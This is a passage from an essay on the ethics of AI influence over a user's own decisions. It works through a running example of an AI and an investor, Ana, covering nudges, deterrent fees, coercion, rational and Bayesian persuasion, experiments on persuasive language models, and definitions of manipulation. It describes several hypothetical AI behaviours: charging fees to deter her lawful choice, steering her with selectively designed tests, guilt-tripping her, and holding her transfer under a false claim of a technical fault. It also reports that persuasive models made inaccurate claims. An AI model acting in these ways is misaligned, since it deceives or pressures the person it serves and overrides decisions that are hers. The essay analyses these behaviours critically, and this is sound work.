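A better way to deal with missing results is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with nudges from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 in the government trials. They estimate that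 selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. According to the blog Data Colada, removing one paper about organic bananas lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4.

The government figure probably understates what nudges can do. An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), notes that the units could rarely change defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and that its main analysis excludes the few cases where they did. Most of the nudges were letters and emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

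If the AI sent this kind of letter to 100 people like Ana, it might change one or two decisions. That is weak protection for her savings, but it also leaves nearly everyone's choice unchanged. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people are equally susceptible to a nudge whether or not it is disclosed, and more susceptible if they already wanted the option it favours. On that evidence, the AI would gain nothing by hiding a nudge from Ana and would find it hard to move her far from what she wants. But these studies mostly tested the same message on many people, and an AI that could design a different nudge for each person might be considerably more effective.

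### Powers that people could build for themselves

A helpful AI usually removes effort, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Devil's Offers" (2008) that this can also be harmful. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might harm people without forcing them to do anything, by offering them dangerous powers they could not have reached alone.

Yudkowsky's example comes from *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright. Superintelligent machines serve a society that forbids no peaceful activity. When a citizen comes of age, he gains command of these machines and can have them rewrite his mind. In one rash moment he could destroy his own memory or judgement, and nobody would be allowed to cure him against his will. Although the machines never violate his liberty, Yudkowsky sees a flaw in this society, because its citizens would be in much less danger if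 they were tempted only by what they could do themselves.

Yudkowsky suggests using effort as a threshold. People could alter their own brains, but they would have to learn the neuroscience and do the work themselves. For the most dangerous changes, they would have to make the scientific discoveries too, and he even imagines a superintelligence banning textbooks in some fields. He thinks it is harder to justify stopping people who have already grown capable of using a power than not handing it to them early.

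Robin Hanson, the economist who studied product bans, objected in the comments that a person's ability to recreate a power is weak evidence that they will use it well. A brilliant neuroscientist, for example, may have terrible judgement about her own life. Another reader pointed out that changing a mind is easier than working out afterwards what went wrong with it.

Meeting the threshold does show persistence, even if it doesn't show wisdom. Someone who studies for ten years to gain a power has wanted it for longer than one rash evening, and has probably learned about its dangers along the way. A reader also replied to Hanson that Yudkowsky may have intended a weak test. If a superintelligence used its best evidence about who would choose well, it could permit only good choices, and people would no longer feel free. A test of skill lets through some people whom the AI expects to fail. But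 it is also unfair, because it gives dangerous freedoms to talented people and withholds them from less able people with equally good judgement.

On Yudkowsky's argument, it matters how Ana came across the venture. If the AI searched ten thousand start-ups for the one she would find hardest to resist and then showed it to her, it helped to create the danger. If she found the venture herself, the AI could decline to draw up the contract or move the money, and she could still arrange both at her bank in an afternoon. This works only if she can use a bank without the AI, because if every payment in town goes through the AI, refusing to help her amounts to a ban.

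### How large a charge should be

Economists have a formula for the size of a protective charge. In *Optimal Sin Taxes* (2006), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin study people with present bias.

Suppose Ana is tempted by an evening of online poker, which would give her pleasure b now and harm h later. In the moment, she multiplies the harm by her present-bias factor β.

- **With no charge:** she plays if b is greater than βh.
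- **By her own calm judgement:** she should play only if b is greater than h.
- **With a charge of t, paid at once:** she plays if b is greater than βh + t.

The charge corrects her mistake if βh + t equals h, so

t = (1 − β)h

If β is 0.7 and h is 10, the charge is 3. Ana then plays only when the evening is worth more than 10 to her, rather than more than 7. She gives up an evening worth 8, which she would have regretted, but still plays on one worth 12, which a ban would also have prevented.

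To set the charge, the AI has to know β and h. It could estimate β by comparing what she chooses for tonight with what she chooses for next week. Estimating h is harder, because h is how bad the harm is for her, and the AI may mind her losses more than she does. If it thinks h is 20, it will charge her 6, and she will give up evenings worth between 10 and 13 that she was right to want.

The AI also has to know that Ana plays because of present bias. If she overrates her skill at poker, the AI would do better to show her how much she has lost. If she isn't making a mistake, β is 1 and the correct charge is zero.

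Governments usually have to charge everyone the same. Suppose half of all players have a β of 0.7, the other half have no bias, and the values of their evenings are evenly spread. A tax of 3 would harm the unbiased players as much as it helped the biased ones, because it would deter the unbiased from evenings they were right to want. If the state returns the revenue to the players, the best single tax is 1.5. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small tax can do more good than harm even when many people are unbiased, because those people give up only purchases they barely wanted.

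To set a refundable deposit, the AI would need to know h but not β. Suppose it takes 10 from Ana when she starts to play and returns it when the harm arrives. She multiplies the refund by 0.7, so the deposit feels like a loss of 3, the same as the corrective tax. A player with no bias values the refund in full and feels no loss. However, the deposit works only if players have the money to spare and feel its loss when they pay.

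### Rich and poor players

The formula measures pleasure, harm and the charge in units of wellbeing, so the AI has to convert the charge into money. Suppose that losing a given percentage of one's savings feels the same to everyone, and that one unit is worth 100 to Ana, who has 200,000 in savings. Her charge of three units is then 300. It would be 3,000 for a player with 2 million and 30 for one with 20,000.

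If everyone pays 300, the richest player loses 0.3 units and the poorest loses 30. With the same β and h as Ana, the richest player still plays whenever an evening is worth more than 7.3, so the charge has almost no effect on him. The poorest player needs an evening worth more than 37, so for her the charge is close to a ban. They may enjoy poker equally and be equally prone to overdoing it.

Finland partly solves this problem for serious speeding offences by setting fines according to income. An AI that knew everyone's finances could scale its charges the same way, but even a scaled charge can shut out someone with no spare money.

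A charge can also make people pay for harm to others, and then nobody has to show that they are making a mistake. Suppose removing the flood defences would expose the outvoted residents to expected damage of 5 million. The town council could charge the supporters of removal a total of 5 million and give it to those residents. If the majority still wanted the defences gone, they would at least bear the cost of the risk. Some of the outvoted residents might object that no payment gives their neighbours a right to flood them.

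### When a price becomes a threat

When an AI charges Ana to deter her, the charge looks more like a penalty than a price, because a seller sets a price hoping that people will pay it. A penalty implies that she is doing something wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the decision being hers.

People may still treat a penalty as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A small fee might make Ana feel she has paid for the right to ignore the AI's warning.

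In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it makes them better off. A man who asks his neighbour for 50 in return for lending him a car is making an offer, because the neighbour would not otherwise have the use of that car. If he asks for 50 in return for not scratching the neighbour's own car, he is making a threat.

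"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick generally used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), instead used a moral baseline, set by what the person has a right to. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and leaves the person no reasonable alternative.

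A powerful AI could easily manipulate a baseline of what usually happens. If it had charged Ana 20% on every risky investment since she was 18, the charge would be normal, and the AI could present a discount as a favour, even though her right to invest her own money had not changed. Nozick's rule gives the same answer as Wertheimer's here, because Ana would prefer the baseline with no charge.

Any charge meant to deter Ana from a decision that is hers to make therefore has the form of a threat, even if it is only 20. It becomes coercive if it leaves her no reasonable alternative to giving in. A charge that only covers the cost of making the transfer, or one she agreed to in advance, is different because it takes nothing she had a right to keep.

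### Three fees for Ana

Suppose the AI adds a fee of 1%, 20% or 300% of whatever Ana invests. She has 200,000 to cover both the investment and the fee. The venture has a 10% chance of success and, if it succeeds, pays 15 times what she invested.

| Fee | Amount invested | Fee paid | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198,020 | 1,980 | 297,000 |
| 20% | 166,667 | 33,333 | 250,000 |
| 300% | 50,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |

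In each case she spends all 200,000, so the bet is favourable in expected money only if the average payout is higher than that.

She can easily afford the 1% fee, which is about as large as many ordinary financial charges, and it will stop her only if she was almost undecided. If the fee is meant to make her pause and check the details, a confirmation step would do that for free.

The 20% fee is harder to judge. Suppose that Ana, thinking calmly, would consider the later harm from the venture equivalent to losing 110,000, but present bias leads her to count only 70% of it. The corrective charge is then 33,000, close to the actual fee of 33,333. But if she has studied the venture for two years and weighs the harm in full, the correct charge is zero, and the AI is taking the fee because it disagrees with her. She can still go ahead, but she has to pay a large sum for a choice she had a right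 to make for free.

The 300% fee turns a favourable bet into a terrible one. She could still go ahead if she cared enough about the venture for other reasons, so the fee is not quite an override. But if the venture has a minimum investment of 100,000, she would need 400,000 to take part. The fee would then be a ban for her, though someone with a million could still pay it. A much lower fee could have the same effect if the AI knew exactly how much she was willing to pay and charged slightly more.

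If the AI wants to limit how much Ana can lose, it could cap her investment at 50,000 and charge her nothing. She would have the same stake in the venture as under the 300% fee, but would keep the other 150,000 whether or not it succeeded. Like the cap, the fee stops her from investing everything, since she has to keep back three-quarters of her money to pay it.

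## Persuasion by reasons

An argument adds no fee or paperwork to Ana's investment. She can read the AI's case against the venture, decide it is wrong and send the money. This kind of open argument, called rational persuasion, therefore looks like the one way of changing her mind that nobody could object to.

*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), a philosophy dissertation, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind solely by giving reasons. The reasons need not be in words. Photographs of animals suffering on a factory farm can count if both people understand that the photographs are offered as evidence. The threat "You'd better recycle, or else" does not count, because the speaker cares only whether the other person recycles, not why.

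The usual view of rational persuasion can be set out as an argument:

1. Rational persuasion changes a person's choice only through her own assessment of the reasons.
2. A choice that rests on her own assessment is governed by her own judgement.
3. Influence that leaves a choice governed by her own judgement does not infringe her autonomy.
4. So rational persuasion does not infringe her autonomy.

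"Rational will" accounts of paternalism, such as the one *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) defends, support this view. They hold that paternalism is wrong because paternalists put their own judgement about someone's ends, or how to pursue them, in place of hers. An AI that cancels Ana's transfer does this, whereas one that argues with her leaves the judgement to her.

The first premise is true by definition, so the argument covers only influence that works through the listener's assessment. Real arguments also persuade through fluency, length, the speaker's reputation and the listener's tiredness. Nor does the argument show that such influence is respectful, because something can be disrespectful without infringing anyone's autonomy.

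### Arguing as a sign of distrust

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader acts out of distrust of that person's agency, conveys the distrust, and intrudes on matters that are that person's own to settle.

Suppose Ana has studied the venture for two years and read everything the AI has read. On the morning of the transfer, the AI sends her an unsolicited page explaining that a 90% chance of loss means nine such ventures in ten fail. The page is true and she is free to ignore it. But she could have worked it out herself, so the AI's only reason to send it is a belief that she can't or hasn't. If the AI had instead found bank statements that contradicted the venture's accounts, sending them would imply nothing about her abilities, because she could not have worked out their contents by thinking.

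An AI can meet some of Tsai's conditions without meeting the others. It might act from distrust of Ana's judgment about risk but hide that distrust from her. If it instead sent the same page to every customer before every large investment, it would intrude on Ana's deliberation without expressing any view of her in particular, much as pilots aren't insulted by having to read a checklist.

Philosophers who take up Tsai's objection disagree about what is wrong in such cases. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means that it interferes in someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. On that account, the AI's page interferes with Ana's attempt to work out what to think, as a bystander would by giving away the answer to a chess problem. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that offering reasons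 can be disrespectful, but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This account would be easier for an AI to apply, because it could ask Ana whether she wants to hear the argument instead of examining its own motives or guessing how she will take a message. If she replies that she has made up her mind and doesn't want to discuss it, sending her an essay the next morning would go against her will, even if the essay is courteous and well reasoned.

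Galley defends persuasion more fully and replies that Tsai's examples depend on things outside persuasion. In Ana's case, the insult lies in the timing and in the assumption that she can't do simple arithmetic, and the AI could avoid both and still make its case. That seems right, but every argument is made at some moment and from some motive, so an AI still has to attend to timing and motive.

Galley also replies that silence can be just as condescending. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he thinks she can't follow the evidence. Galley argues that David treats her as a thing to manage, and that trying to persuade her would show at least a little trust. Tsai accepts part of this. In a passage Galley quotes, he writes that a persuader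 has to expect the other person to be "capable of forming the correct judgment" once she has the reasons.

Persuasion unavoidably involves some distrust, since nobody argues with a person they believe to be right. Galley advises attributing a disagreement to a particular error rather than to an inability to think about the subject. The AI might tell Ana that three of the venture's five customers belong to the founder's brother, which she may have missed, but it should not tell her that she is too excited to think straight.

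The case for speaking up is weaker for Ana than for Rebecca, because Galley is writing about moral disagreements and Rebecca's decision affects a child, while Ana's concerns her own savings. An AI would be paternalistic in Galley's sense if it kept quiet because it thought Ana would never understand, but not if it kept quiet because the decision is hers.

Galley also considers the worry that persuasion makes people defer when they should be deciding. He thinks the real danger is an "authoritative air", as when someone gives reasons and expects the listener to see their force, but leaves her no room to argue back. An AI that has been right about nearly everything for years would have difficulty avoiding that air. Ana might accept its argument without understanding it, because the AI is usually right. That can be a sensible way to decide, as it is with a good doctor. But she is then relying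 on the AI's record rather than its reasons, and the usual view no longer applies.

### Steering with true evidence

An adviser can also decide which evidence comes to exist. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much influence this gives with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both initially think the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly.

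The same numbers apply to an investor. Suppose Ana is now considering a safer class of ventures, and she and the AI agree that 30% of them are ruinous and the rest are sound. She minds joining a ruinous venture as much as missing a sound one, so she withdraws if the chance of ruin is at least 50%. The AI would like her to withdraw from all of them because it thinks nobody should put all their savings into one company. She would always invest without further evidence, and would withdraw 30% of the time if a test could perfectly identify the ruinous ventures.

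The AI instead picks a test that flags every ruinous venture and 3/7 of the sound ones. It might check whether the founder has ever missed a loan payment, if that is true of all the founders of ruinous ventures and three in seven of the others. Out of 100 ventures:

- 30 are ruinous, and the test flags all 30.
- 70 are sound, and the test flags 30 of them and clears 40.

Half of the 60 flagged ventures are ruinous, so a flag raises the chance of ruin to exactly 0.5, and Ana withdraws. She therefore withdraws 60% of the time, although only 30% of the ventures are ruinous. The AI reports every result truthfully, and she draws the right conclusion from each one.

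The AI can't get Ana to withdraw more often than this. If the test flagged half of the sound ventures, only 30 of the 65 flagged ventures (46%) would be ruinous, and she would invest despite the flag. If the starting probability of ruin is p and she withdraws only when it reaches a higher probability q, the AI can get her to withdraw at most p/q of the time. The test has to be more accurate to persuade a listener who is harder to convince. If Ana withdrew only at 0.75, for example, it could flag no more than 1/7 of the sound ventures, and she would withdraw at most 40% of the time.

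Ana gains nothing from the test. Without it she would join all 100 ventures and be right about 70 of them. With it she avoids the 30 ruinous ventures and joins 40 sound ones but misses the other 30 sound ones, so she is again right 70 times. A perfect test would make her right every time.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The AI can design any test it likes, but it must choose the test before it knows the result and can't hide a result it dislikes. Ana knows how often the test flags sound ventures, updates her beliefs correctly, and withdraws when the two options are equally good. Kamenica (2019) notes that the model gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do. This is why Ana can take a flag at face value here, although she had to discount the AI's unverifiable claims in the cheap talk model. The AI must also know her threshold. If it thinks she withdraws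 at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.55, its test never changes her decision. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge and likewise finds that his result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is. Real ventures are also rarely just "ruinous" or "sound". One contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion that applies the model to persuasive AI, expects that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

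The AI must also want Ana to withdraw from sound ventures. If it wanted only to keep her out of ruinous ones, it would choose the perfect test, even if it feared ruin far more than she did, because that test would give them both what they wanted. But perfect tests are rare, and among imperfect ones, a more cautious AI would tend to prefer those with more false alarms.

Ana is worse off if she doesn't know the false alarm rate. If she thinks a flag means certain ruin, the AI can make her withdraw every time by checking for something true of every venture, such as whether it has ever lost money in a quarter. So the AI should tell her how often sound ventures fail the same test. Better still, she could choose what it investigates.

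Choosing who hears which argument can also mislead. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this point about advertising and political campaigns that target particular audiences using only rational persuasion. An AI that opposed removing the town's flood defences could tell homeowners about insurance premiums, parents about the primary school on low ground, and shopkeepers about lost trade. Each group would hear something true and relevant, but might take it for the main reason to keep the defences. If the AI published a single case for everyone, residents could discuss it together and notice what it had left out.

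### How persuasive AI has become

In the model, Ana reasons perfectly. Many experiments have now studied how ordinary listeners respond to persuasion, mostly about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to win participants over to a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

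Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers also tried eight strategies, and telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinion less than that plain instruction did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their training after initial development were 3.5 points apart, whereas the researchers expect a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model to add about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points.

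Most of the factors that made the models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Across the strategies the researchers compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Automated checks, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models were less accurate when they argued most effectively. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

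The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly, in which case a more reliable AI could be just as persuasive without them.

A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three studies, the conversations were about ten UK policy stances, and the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows the effect of each group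 of human persuaders and how much further the AI systems moved opinion, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | Further effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

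The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their average effect rose by one point, which could have been chance. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

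The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

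In a fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Maier, Wong and colleagues had found that chatbot advice left donations unchanged. One difference may be that this AI had instructions to raise money, which suggests that an AI's instructions matter as well as its ability.

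When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

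### From policy opinions to Ana's savings

Changing a stranger's view on a policy is very different from changing Ana's decision. Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, and the money involved is a £1 bonus rather than 200,000. Ana also knows far more about her venture than most people know about the policies in these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who already knew the issue well. Participants were also being paid to stay and talk, while Ana can close the window. An average shift of 13 points on a scale doesn't mean that 13 people in 100 would cancel an investment.

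Other differences make the experiments look too reassuring. Tailoring arguments to the listener added little in 2025, but those models had at most a participant's stated opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that has managed Ana's affairs for ten years could use the past decisions she regrets to predict which argument would work. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. According to the 2026 study, messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and Ana may trust her AI as she would an old friend.

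The fading of persuasion's effects doesn't protect Ana much either. A voter who changes her mind for a week will usually vote as she would have anyway. But if Ana cancels the transfer on the evening of the conversation and the venture then closes to new money, she can't undo her decision when the effect fades.

Two findings seem likely to carry over beyond politics: a fast stream of relevant claims is persuasive, and listeners are poor at telling which of the claims are true. Ana would have an advantage over the participants on either point only if she had time to check the claims.

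### Sound arguments that almost nobody can resist

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, discusses the threat of "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for influence that is overpowering, cheap and easy to use on a large scale. Klenk warns that persuasion with good aims can still use manipulative means, such as bypassing a person's reasoning. But suppose the AI's argument to Ana does not bypass her reasoning. Its premises are true, its conclusion follows from them, and 95 of 100 people in her position would give up the investment after hearing it.

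An AI's argument isn't disrespectful just because it persuades almost everyone. Almost everyone who follows the proof that there is no largest prime number accepts it because they see that it is right, and a teacher who presents it does her pupils no wrong. Requiring the AI to make its case less clear, so that more people get the answer wrong, would hardly show them more respect.

But a pupil can check each step of the proof, and careful checking would expose a false one. With a very skilful persuader, Ana has to ask whether a bad argument would have convinced her equally well. Suppose she starts out thinking the AI's case is as likely to be sound as unsound. If the AI convinces 95% of listeners with sound cases and 10% with unsound ones, being convinced should raise her confidence that the case is sound from 50% to about 90%. If it convinces 95% with sound cases and 90% with unsound ones,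 her confidence should rise only to about 51%. Her agreement then mostly reflects the AI's skill and gives her almost no evidence about the venture, even if the AI happens to be right.

Even when an argument is sound, Ana's own judgement governs her choice only if her agreement depends on the argument being good. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) asks when a strategy for changing attitudes produces a rational change. An AI that could talk Ana into the venture as easily as out of it would fail that test whichever it did. The first premise of the usual view requires her assessment of the reasons to change her mind, and here that assessment would have contributed little.

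Arguments about how to live raise a further difficulty. Whether Ana should invest depends on her values as well as on the forecast, so an argument against investing needs a premise about what she values. If the AI is persuasive enough to talk her into that premise too, it can make its argument look sound by changing her values.

### Room to disagree

The AI could give Ana the best case for investing alongside its own case against it, so that a bad argument is less likely to persuade her. However, an AI that writes both cases can weaken one without saying anything false. It would be fairer to let the founder reply, or to have a separate system with no stake in the outcome argue for the venture. Giving both cases equal space can also make a 90% chance of loss look like an even chance, so the AI should show its forecast beside them. It should also let Ana respond, and change its forecast if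 she is right.

Ana also needs sources she can check. Checking 37 claims at three minutes each would take her almost two hours, for a conversation that lasted about fifteen minutes. The AI could instead give her the five claims that matter most to its forecast, each with its source document, and write at a pace that lets her think of objections. In the 2026 experiments, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed.

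Because persuasion fades, an AI that wanted Ana to stay persuaded would have a reason to return to the subject every week. She and the AI could agree beforehand that it will make its full case once per decision and reopen the matter only if she asks or the facts change. This is stricter than a rule against nagging, because it also excludes unprompted new arguments from the same facts, even interesting ones.

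Finally, she should be able to decide away from the persuader. The AI could give her a written copy of its case and suggest that she sleep on it or show it to a friend, without delaying the transfer if she would rather go ahead. If she changes her mind the next day, she can use the copy to check whether she has found a flaw in the argument or forgotten part of it.

All of this makes the AI less persuasive, even when it is right. In the 2026 study, the limits on length and speed made the AI about four points less persuasive, roughly the gap between it and the coached debaters. Some people like Ana would lose savings that a faster, more relentless argument would have protected. An AI could reasonably relax the limits if she asked it to argue as hard as it could. Its confidence that she is making a mistake would be a poor reason to relax them, since it would be that confident in almost every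 case where it would argue.

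## When influence becomes manipulation

Suppose the AI has made its case against the venture once, at a human pace, and Ana isn't persuaded. It then reminds her how many years she has spent building her savings, and says how let down it would feel if she threw them away. Most people would call this manipulation, even though Ana can see exactly what the AI is doing and can still send the money.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, but it can't be everything in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), anyone who defined it that way and also thought it always wrong would have to reject every influence except argument. A good definition should include guilt trips but exclude dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative even though the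 applicant wants to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their 2019 definition, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) manipulation* (2021), the person isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. If the person sees through it, the manipulator has only attempted to manipulate them. The definition fits a savings account that the AI has quietly pre-selected as the destination for Ana's money. It also clearly separates manipulation from threats and arguments, which both work in the open. Klenk thinks this is its main attraction. If Ana goes along willingly with an influence she can see, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

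He still rejects the definition, because guilt trips are often open. Nagging is open too. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening hides neither the method nor the aim. Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. A patient may not notice one of the nurses assisting in his operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone want a drink. If "bypass" is meant literally, hardly anything else qualifies, because Ana may think hard throughout even a guilt trip. If it covers any influence that isn't a reason, it includes the interview suit and a gruesome film about texting at the wheel. Counting suitable emotions as reasons could exclude the film, but someone would then have to say which emotions are suitable,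 which was much of the original problem. Some philosophers now say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons so that the person responds to them badly.

Robert Noggle starts from the ways in which states of mind can be faulty. A belief can be false, an emotion can be inappropriate, and attention can settle on something that matters little to the choice. In 1996 he defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Noggle's original version judged faults by the influencer's own standards, so an AI that sincerely thought Ana ought to be terrified would not manipulate her by terrifying her. Under versions with an objective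 standard, the AI would be manipulating her if her terror were out of proportion.

Nagging is a problem for this account too. A parent who gives in and buys the phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement. The wider account covers a parent who knows that the phone is a bad idea, but not one who reasonably decides that giving in is worth it for a quiet house.

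In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk defines manipulation as influence with a particular goal, where the manipulator's choice of method isn't explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. He used to call this carelessness, but the word suggested laziness, and manipulators can scheme very carefully. The definition fits a video site's recommendation system, which offers whatever keeps people watching. A harder case, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. Klenk is inclined to count this as manipulative, but if the arguments are good and the voters can check them, it is hard to see what the voters have to complain about. He also accepts that his definition could class too many AI systems as manipulative.

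Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, but in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) he suggests that it is influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He demonstrated manipulation in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He told the interviewer that he had worked on his book about manipulation for 15 years, had two children and two dogs, and didn't know how he would cope if people disliked the book. Then he pointed out that he had just been manipulative.

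His definition covers open guilt trips as well as tricks, but it may be too broad. The AI's unsolicited page of simple arithmetic would show little respect for Ana's capacity to deliberate, but it would hardly be manipulative.

### The accounts applied to six cases

The differences are easier to see when all five accounts face the same cases:

- **A graphic warning:** the AI shows Ana, who already knows the odds, a truthful film of bailiffs emptying a bankrupt investor's flat.
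- **An undisclosed default:** it pre-selects a savings account for her money and doesn't mention it.
- **A disclosed default:** it does the same, with a note saying that it hopes she will leave the setting alone.
- **A one-sided argument:** it lists five real weaknesses of the venture and leaves out the strengths.
- **An appeal to guilt:** it tells her that she would be letting it down.
- **A false fault:** it holds her transfer for three days and blames a technical problem.

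In the table, "yes" means the influence is manipulation on that account. The verdicts are based on the definitions as written, and the definitions' authors might disagree with some of the verdicts. "Bypassing reason" is used in its looser sense.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty states of mind | Indifference to reasons | Disrespect for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
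| Graphic warning | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Undisclosed default | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed default | No | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| One-sided argument | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Appeal to guilt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False fault | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No case counts as manipulation on all five accounts. The appeal to guilt isn't hidden. The false fault doesn't bypass Ana's reason, because she reasons correctly from the false premise that the system is down to the conclusion that there is no point in trying again today. The undisclosed default may not give her a false belief, since she may have no belief about where the money will go. But each of the three is manipulation on four of the five accounts, so an AI could rule them out without waiting for philosophers to agree on which is right.

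The disclosed default does best because it isn't clearly manipulative on any of the accounts. It might still bypass Ana's reason if she leaves it in place out of inertia, but not if she reads the note and takes it as advice.

The two accounts give different verdicts on the graphic warning because they rest on different questions. For Noggle, it matters whether Ana's fear is appropriate to a 90% chance of losing everything. For Klenk, it matters whether the AI picked the film to help her grasp what ruin would be like, or because films of bailiffs had stopped other people's transfers. An auditor would have to talk to Ana to answer Noggle's question and look at how the AI selects its messages to answer Klenk's.

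Some philosophers think drawing these boundaries is a distraction. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter by Anne Barnhill, who suggests asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and whether that feature is really a problem. Ana objects to the false fault because the AI lied to her about her own money, and to the guilt trip because she doesn't owe the AI her savings. Both complaints make sense whatever "manipulation" means, but a rule against manipulation still has to make clear what an AI should avoid in cases nobody has thought of yet.

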